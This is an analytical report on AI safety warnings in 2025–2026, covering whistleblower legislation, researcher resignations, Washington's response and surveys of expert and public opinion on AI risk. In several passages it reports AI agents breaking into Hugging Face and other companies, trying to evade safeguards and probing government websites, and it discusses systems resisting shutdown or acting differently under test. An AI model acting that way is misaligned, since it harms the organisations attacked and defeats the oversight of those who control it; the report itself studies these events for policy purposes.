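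Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. Companies could not force her into private arbitration, and she would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect Ruth much better than California's law does if she took her results to a manager, an official or a member of Congress. It would not meet the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter, because it is not designed to protect people who go to the press.

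Even a good law might not help someone who can't prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Other employees could conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

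### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build superintelligent systems that could improve themselves, and of "gambling with our lives". He asked for more coordination between companies and thought a temporary pause in improving their models might be necessary. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

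His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety research was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected any company in a race to cut corners eventually.

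Coxon was mainly reporting what his colleagues believed and how they justified carrying on, so he was not a whistleblower in the way that Ruth would be, with a test result that customers needed to know. Still, outsiders can't easily observe what he described. In his post, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, then admit their fears in private.

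Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, was able to confirm part of this. Most reports of his reply focused on his estimate of extinction risk, but he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The second statement is probably more useful to a policymaker, because nobody can check his estimate, but whether Anthropic has a plan is a matter of fact that he ought to know, as the person in charge of making one.

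Two other safety researchers spoke up that week. The Indian Express reports that Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, told NBC there were "no adults in the room", and that Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, worried that progress might be too fast for people to prepare. Both had moved to METR, a non-profit that measures whether AI systems could become dangerous, where they could keep studying the problem without working for a company racing to build such systems. Physicists who left the Manhattan Project did not have that option.

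### The response in Washington

The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that more lawmakers responded than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that some of them had rarely taken part in debates about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI, but their letters were about the break-in at Hugging Face, which is easier for a senator to investigate than a 10% chance of extinction, and about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade safeguards elsewhere.

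President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also called the warnings a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee review their findings. The accord is voluntary, so a company that released a model after an auditor reported a danger would be breaking its promise without breaking the law.

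On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Less than three weeks earlier, Cruz had gone on television and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Counting the politicians who express concern is clearly a bad way to predict how they will vote, though a senator can sincerely want a law and still dislike a particular bill.

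The companies moved faster. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman made the same promise that day. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon had asked for something like this, but OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, which gave it a reason to stop apart from his post.

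The congressional elections on 3 November seemed to favour new AI rules. Democrats won control of both chambers, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members who plan to write AI bills and respond quickly to accidents. However, the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters who cared about data centres may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than extinction.

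By 4 December the outgoing Congress had not enacted any of the main AI safety bills.

- The House Science Committee had approved eleven bills in July, drawn from a broad bipartisan package. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report accidents and accept independent review. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, was rewriting it, and the other had not agreed to her changes.
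- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the government order them to do so. It was still with the Homeland Security Committee, though its author hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.
- The House version of the whistleblower bill had been waiting for 18 months for a committee to consider amendments and vote on it.

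According to AP, lawmakers had not decided which of these ideas to include in a final law, or whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump could also veto whatever they passed.

Twelve weeks is not long for Congress, so it would be unfair to call Coxon's warning a failure yet. Berg's letter about recombinant DNA took 23 months to lead to binding guidelines. But 44 months after the March 2023 letter that called for a pause, there was still no federal law to govern the most powerful models.

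### Whether warnings serve the companies

Many people suspect that AI companies profit from warnings about their own products, for instance because the warnings serve as advertising. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some critics also say that large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away and strict licensing might have prevented that.

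The worry about competition is reasonable. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million a year. This is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. If every company has to pay for an audit, the large one might gain more from losing a rival than the audit costs.

But the effect depends on whom the law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A system that a company offers to others would be covered only if it had also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The small company in the example would be exempt. Thresholds like these burden incumbents and exempt new competitors until they become large, so someone worried about unfair rules can learn more from a bill's thresholds than from a list of the companies supporting it.

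Companies may gain more from a single set of national rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements the week Coxon resigned. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. A company facing strict laws in California and New York might welcome a milder federal law that replaced them, and could truthfully say it was asking for regulation.

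A joint slowdown could also serve the companies by reducing competition between them. In September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken competition law by agreeing to slow down. Customers lose something when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, whatever the reason. If the danger is as great as Coxon thinks, that loss is worth accepting, but it is a good reason for a government to supervise such an agreement rather than leave it to the companies.

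The advertising theory is worse at explaining what people said. A company that wants to impress investors has no obvious reason to let its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products. The beliefs also came before the products. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He didn't invent the idea to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later for raising money and recruiting researchers.

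Several of the best-known warnings came from people who stood to lose money by giving them. Kokotajlo is the clearest example, because he refused to sign when he didn't yet know that OpenAI would back down. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up shares that would have become his after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but they give little reason to doubt him, because he also accused OpenAI and asked for a slowdown that would probably make those shares less valuable. Bengio and Russell work at universities and have no model to sell.

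The objection is therefore strong when a company proposes a particular rule, but weak when an employee leaves and criticises the company. When a chief executive warns about extinction and proposes a policy, listeners should judge the warning and the policy separately, and ask whom the policy would burden.

### Why timing is not enough

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first state law on independent auditors of AI systems. The warning could at most have made Newsom slightly keener to sign it, because a senator had introduced the bill in early 2025 and the legislature had finished its session on 31 August.

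The federal response raises the same problem, because several other things happened that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Two House members publish a draft of the Great American AI Act, with audits and incident reports |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agent broke into Hugging Face; Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
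| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three companies |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord; Cruz blocks Warner's bill |

Most of the important bills were already in Congress before Coxon resigned. The break-ins are an obvious alternative explanation for the alarm in September, since lawmakers had by then had weeks of news about AI agents that their makers had failed to contain. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts in July to strengthen federal oversight, including a Trump administration proposal for an independent body to vet AI models.

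The break-ins don't explain everything either. The FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its authors had published a draft of it in June. Early that month, Trump had also signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) call the order a bigger step than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

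Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that seems to have prompted it. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, but the attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Perhaps most of the bill was written before the attack, or perhaps it was written in a hurry.

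Comparing the warnings of 2024 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how much the break-ins mattered. The Right to Warn signatories in 2024 were insiders who had taken similar risks to Coxon and Hubinger and shared their worry about extinction, but they attracted far less attention in Congress. The clearest legislative result was Grassley's bill, eleven months later. Coxon and Hubinger spoke in 2026 after a summer of break-ins, and dozens of lawmakers responded within days. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. This suggests that an accident can make people much more receptive to a warning. But AI systems had also become far more capable by 2026, an election was two months away and Hubinger had given a frightening number, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the break-ins.

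It would help to know what lawmakers and their staff were drafting before each event and what they changed afterwards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is probably the best candidate for a bill inspired by researchers' warnings, because it deals with the danger that Coxon and the October 2025 signatories described, and no break-in had involved a superintelligence. But one criterion in its definition of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without permission, as the agents had done in July.

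## What AI researchers say about risk, and why they disagree

Surveys reach researchers who never sign letters or talk to journalists, but the results of the two largest seem to conflict on how common Coxon's fears are. In one, the typical researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5%. In the other, only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures could be accurate, but quoting only one can make the field look frightened or calm.

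### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it asked 1,321 of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The mean is so much higher because some people gave very large answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median, or middle answer, is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the most worried researcher raised her answer to 95%, the mean would rise to 24.2% but the median would stay at 5%. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, though it doesn't show that a minority are much more worried.

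The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked another 661 researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was higher, at 10%, as was the mean, at 19.4%. Taken literally, the two sets of answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two random groups. Perhaps mentioning control gave people a specific story to imagine. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the percentages are rough impressions of its size.

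An experiment by other researchers raises a more serious doubt. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower if they had just seen the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably come across other rare dangers, yet their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

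Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so alarmed researchers may be overrepresented. Grace has good evidence that this does not explain the 5% median. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This last point is a slightly awkward defence, however, because people who have thought little about a question may not be the best judges of it.

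AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Opinion shifted less than the doubling suggests, because people tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

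Both surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams, so the interviews don't show what most employees think.

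### The greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. They thought asking for probabilities hid the variety of researchers' concerns, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team, at University College London, collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random sample of 99,516 of them. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The questionnaires they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations, which Grace rounds to 4% when she compares the survey unfavourably with her own. She has an obvious interest in the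 comparison, but 4% is the fairer figure to compare with her 15%.

The open question drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. One researcher drafted the categories from a tenth of the answers, and the others helped refine them. The largest category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

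Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, but almost every share is small because there are so many categories. Bias had 4.5% and inequality 3.8%, and few people would conclude that AI researchers don't care about either.

The result also depends on how answers are grouped. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may belong to more than one. That is still a small minority, but about as large as the group most worried about misinformation.

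The survey also compared researchers with the British public, using questions from a 2023 poll by the Office for National Statistics. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Most researchers (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, though the team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest.

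### How one researcher could give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and a 90% chance that criminals will use it to defraud millions of people. She would tell AI Impacts 5% and tell O'Donovan's team that she worries most about malicious use. Many researchers seem to hold similar views. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 about eleven troubling scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Grace writes that AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction.

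A small survey from October 2026 found both patterns in a single sample. The technology website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, the most common answer, and fewer than 28.2% chose alignment problems. Some of the people who gave at least 10% must therefore have chosen something other than alignment, though some of them may have had in mind a catastrophe caused by malicious users.

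The two answers are consistent, but surprising together. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 400 million deaths, so someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would find it hard to put misinformation first. Researchers who do so may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than death when they answered 5%. They may, like most people, worry more about dangers that are close or that they can do something about. Or they may not quite believe their own number. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to a legislator because only the last is a reason to discount the 5%.

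### Familiarity and nearness

Some researchers may be calm because they don't know the arguments for concern. To test this, Field asked the 111 experts in his survey how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

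Field found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. People who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the first view. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well.

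Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only modestly. Roughly 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so 15% is about four of them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short text, though reading one passage is much less than knowing a field. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many people who doubt the size of the danger still think somebody should work on it.

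The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers behind nuclear missiles, argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are highly uncertain about it, because they have seen how many judgements went into that knowledge. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are also highly uncertain. People in between, who use or promote the technology but did not do the measurements, are the most confident. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the "certainty trough". If the same pattern holds for AI, a chief executive or a commentator will usually sound surer than the person who trained the model.

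O'Donovan and colleagues claim that their results support this idea, but they did not test it. They found that researchers worry about many different things, which doesn't show that the researchers are uncertain, because each could be sure about a different danger. To test the idea, someone would have to ask engineers, managers and outsiders how wide a range of probabilities they each consider reasonable.

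Field's safety researchers knew the arguments best and had the most decided views about whether people overstate the risks. This seems to contradict the certainty trough, but knowing the arguments about a future system is different from knowing the systems that exist, and the safety researchers knew slightly less than the other respondents about practical machine learning. An engineer who sees every day how unreliable a model is may underestimate its successors, and a safety researcher may know every argument about superintelligence without ever having observed a superintelligent system. Neither has the kind of knowledge of future AI that MacKenzie's engineers had of missiles.

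### The main positions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their research on neural networks. They disagree about the risks of AI, and since an outsider can't choose between them by comparing credentials, it helps to know what each of them argues.

Hinton argues that people have never made anything more intelligent than themselves and don't know whether they could live alongside it. He says such a system could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design viruses. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. Bengio is most worried about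 systems that act on their own instead of just answering questions, because they could evade human control. He also thinks there is much less time to respond than there was with climate change.

LeCun thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same desire. This is a good answer to the worry that AI would crave power as humans do, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine might resist being switched off simply because it could not then finish its task. LeCun has also compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe by improving them over many years, but that comparison depends on people surviving AI's early failures.

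In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubt that anyone can estimate these probabilities, compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to change the world because businesses and governments had to reorganise before they could use them well. If AI spreads as slowly, there will be time to discover its faults and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents, misuse and inequality seriously but reject policies that assume a sudden superintelligence. The weak point in their argument is that some dangers may not depend on adoption. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

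O'Donovan and colleagues take the small share of answers about existential risk as a sign that researchers see AI as normal technology. That reading calls for caution, because 51% of respondents to their survey agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some respondents may have meant little more than a very capable assistant. But among those who expected AGI, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. Expectations about the technology seem to shape what people fear from it, although most people in both groups named other concerns.

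Some researchers decline to give any estimate. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate. An average of the estimates would leave out this third group, though their answer may be the most sensible.

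### Facts, forecasts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people could check now. If Hinton and LeCun disagreed about whether Ruth's model behaves differently when it recognises a test, they could run more trials. Others seem to be about facts but are about definitions. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More experiments might not settle this, because people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

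Disagreements about extinction are mostly about forecasts. Researchers differ, for instance, on whether existing methods can lead to AGI. Just over half of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. People who think a breakthrough is needed have less reason to fear the next model, though a breakthrough could come without warning.

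Researchers can also give inconsistent forecasts when a question is reworded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. When it asked the same thing about every occupation, the answer was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The gap was still 56 years in the later survey. When two researchers give dates 30 years apart, that difference may be smaller than the difference between the answers one of them would give to the two wordings.

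Two people can also agree on every forecast and still want different things. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad long-term outcome from machines that outperform people at everything. One of them might want to slow down to avoid the bad outcome, and another might want to hurry because people die each year of diseases that AI could cure. When AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. These answers mix forecasts with values. A legislator could separate the two by asking a researcher who wants a pause whether she would still want one if she thought the risk was half as large, or a tenth. If she would even at a tenth, more evidence about the probability is unlikely to change her mind.

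### Who should reduce the risks

AI researchers agree more about responsibility than about the probability of harm. Two thirds of O'Donovan's respondents thought that whoever creates an AI system should be accountable for its effects on the world. This is hard to reconcile with Bridgman's view that society could not make scientists answer for the uses of their work. But most respondents worked at universities, and some may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves. In nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question, respondents blamed the way people use AI, which is closer to Bridgman's view.

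In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of 272 experts to rate how responsible seven kinds of organisation and people were for dealing with each of 24 risks. They used a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The ratings combined obligation, capability and causal influence, which are much the same considerations as in the arguments that base a duty to warn on capacity and contribution.

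The panel rated each group's responsibility for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The panel agreed most closely about the risks of malicious use and unsafe systems. Governments, regulators and standards bodies usually received a 4 or 5 too. Users and the rest of the public mostly received a 2 or 3, since they can do little about most of the dangers. The panel also gave comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power, which is surprising because developers can't train large models without them.

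The panel's reasons were more informative than its scores. One expert held developers mainly responsible because they decide how a model works. Another thought governments were even more responsible than companies because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. The panel gave both high scores on almost every risk, so each could still wait for the other to act, which is the problem of many hands among institutions. The panel didn't rate individual employees, so Ruth can't learn from its answers what she must do. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel included policy advisers and governance specialists from 37 countries as well as AI researchers.

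### Most of the answers are old

Nearly all of this evidence predates the break-ins of summer 2026. Even the expert survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ended that June. The surveys also asked about very different events, so their percentages do not estimate the same thing.

| Source | Fieldwork | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
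| Portfolio, on the next AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
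| Alliancy, on the Cybernews survey | October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |

The summer's events could have changed opinions in either direction. Some researchers might have become less sure that people could always turn off a misbehaving system when hundreds of agents joined an attack, while others might have been reassured that people did stop them. The Cybernews survey gives no sign of a sudden increase in alarm, since the share of researchers who gave at least 10% was no higher than in December 2024. But it had only 103 respondents and worded the question differently. The best way to find out would be for AI Impacts to repeat its old questions and publish the answers sooner.

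## How experts, the public and policymakers differ on AI

On most questions, AI researchers are far more optimistic about AI than the public, even though the typical researcher sees a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. O'Donovan's team found this difference when it compared researchers with the British public, and surveys in the United States and Germany show the same pattern.

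### American experts and the American public

The main American comparison of expert and public opinion is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. From August to October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew drew them from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and kept only respondents who confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts may never have built a model. Pew could not weight the experts' answers in the same way because there is no reliable count of AI experts, so the expert figures describe only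 the people who replied.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
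| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

Experts and the public can both be right about whether AI will benefit them personally. Most of the experts earn their living from AI, so they have good reason to expect it to benefit them, while a translator has good reason to expect the opposite. But the two groups also made conflicting predictions about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs, and at least one of them will turn out to be wrong. The public was also more worried about job losses, with 56% extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of experts, in Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

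Men were more optimistic than women in both groups, particularly among the experts, where 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Since the overall figure for experts was 56%, roughly three quarters of them must have been men. An equal number of men and women would have lowered that figure to about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%, so the experts' gender balance explains only a small part of the gap.

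When Pew asked Americans again in June 2026 how concerned or excited they were about AI, their answers were almost the same as in August 2024. But that was before the news that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Weighing risk against benefit

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, studied how people form an overall opinion of AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or destroying many jobs. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how good or bad. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. After removing careless and incomplete responses, they had answers from 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of whom worked in Germany.

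On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely, more useful and less risky than the public did. Their overall verdict was −4, compared with the public's −20. Brauner and colleagues then calculated how closely each person's verdict (*V*) followed their ratings of risk (*R*) and benefit (*B*):

Public: *V* = −3.6 − 0.36*R* + 0.70*B*

Experts: *V* = −10.1 − 0.20*R* + 0.62*B*

Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public (0.36 against 0.70) and about a third as much as benefit for the experts (0.20 against 0.62). To be liked as much as before, a scenario that seemed 10 points riskier would have to seem about 5 points more useful to a typical member of the public, but only about 3 points more to an expert.

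Experts reached a more favourable verdict on AI than the public because they saw less risk and more benefit. The difference in how the two groups weighted risk and benefit contributed nothing to the average gap. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit. Putting those into the experts' formula gives a verdict of about −20, the same as the public's own. Putting the experts' ratings (19.3 and 15.3) into the public's formula gives about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own verdict.

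The experts' weights are also imprecise because there were so few experts, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a seventh to a half. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through their own networks as well as from journals and conferences, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

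The experts thought some of the harmful scenarios were more likely than the public did, and others less likely. They were more confident than the public that criminals would misuse AI (+91 against +68) and much more confident that AI would favour certain groups (+67 against +13). The public was more inclined than the experts to expect that people would lose control of AI (+18 against −24). Neither group thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but the experts rejected the idea far more firmly than the public (−76 against −20).

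Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so these figures need some caution. The public also gave the destruction of humanity a mild rating of −43, which suggests that some people misread the question or clicked without thinking. Careless answers would pull the public's averages towards the middle. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the experts' averages varied more because experts have a more nuanced view of AI, but careless answers from the public and the small number of experts per scenario could produce the same pattern.

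### Ambivalence

Averages can also hide people who see both great danger and great promise in AI. In Pew's surveys, 38% of both experts and the public said they were equally concerned and excited. People who are very concerned and very excited would choose that answer, but so would people who hardly think about AI.

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues applied latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, to a survey of 2,700 Americans. This separated the "ambivalent", who saw high risks and high benefits, from the "indifferent", who saw little of either. In 2025 Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a similar analysis of 2,352 AI scientists, grouping them by how they saw risks and benefits, and again found ambivalence among the patterns.

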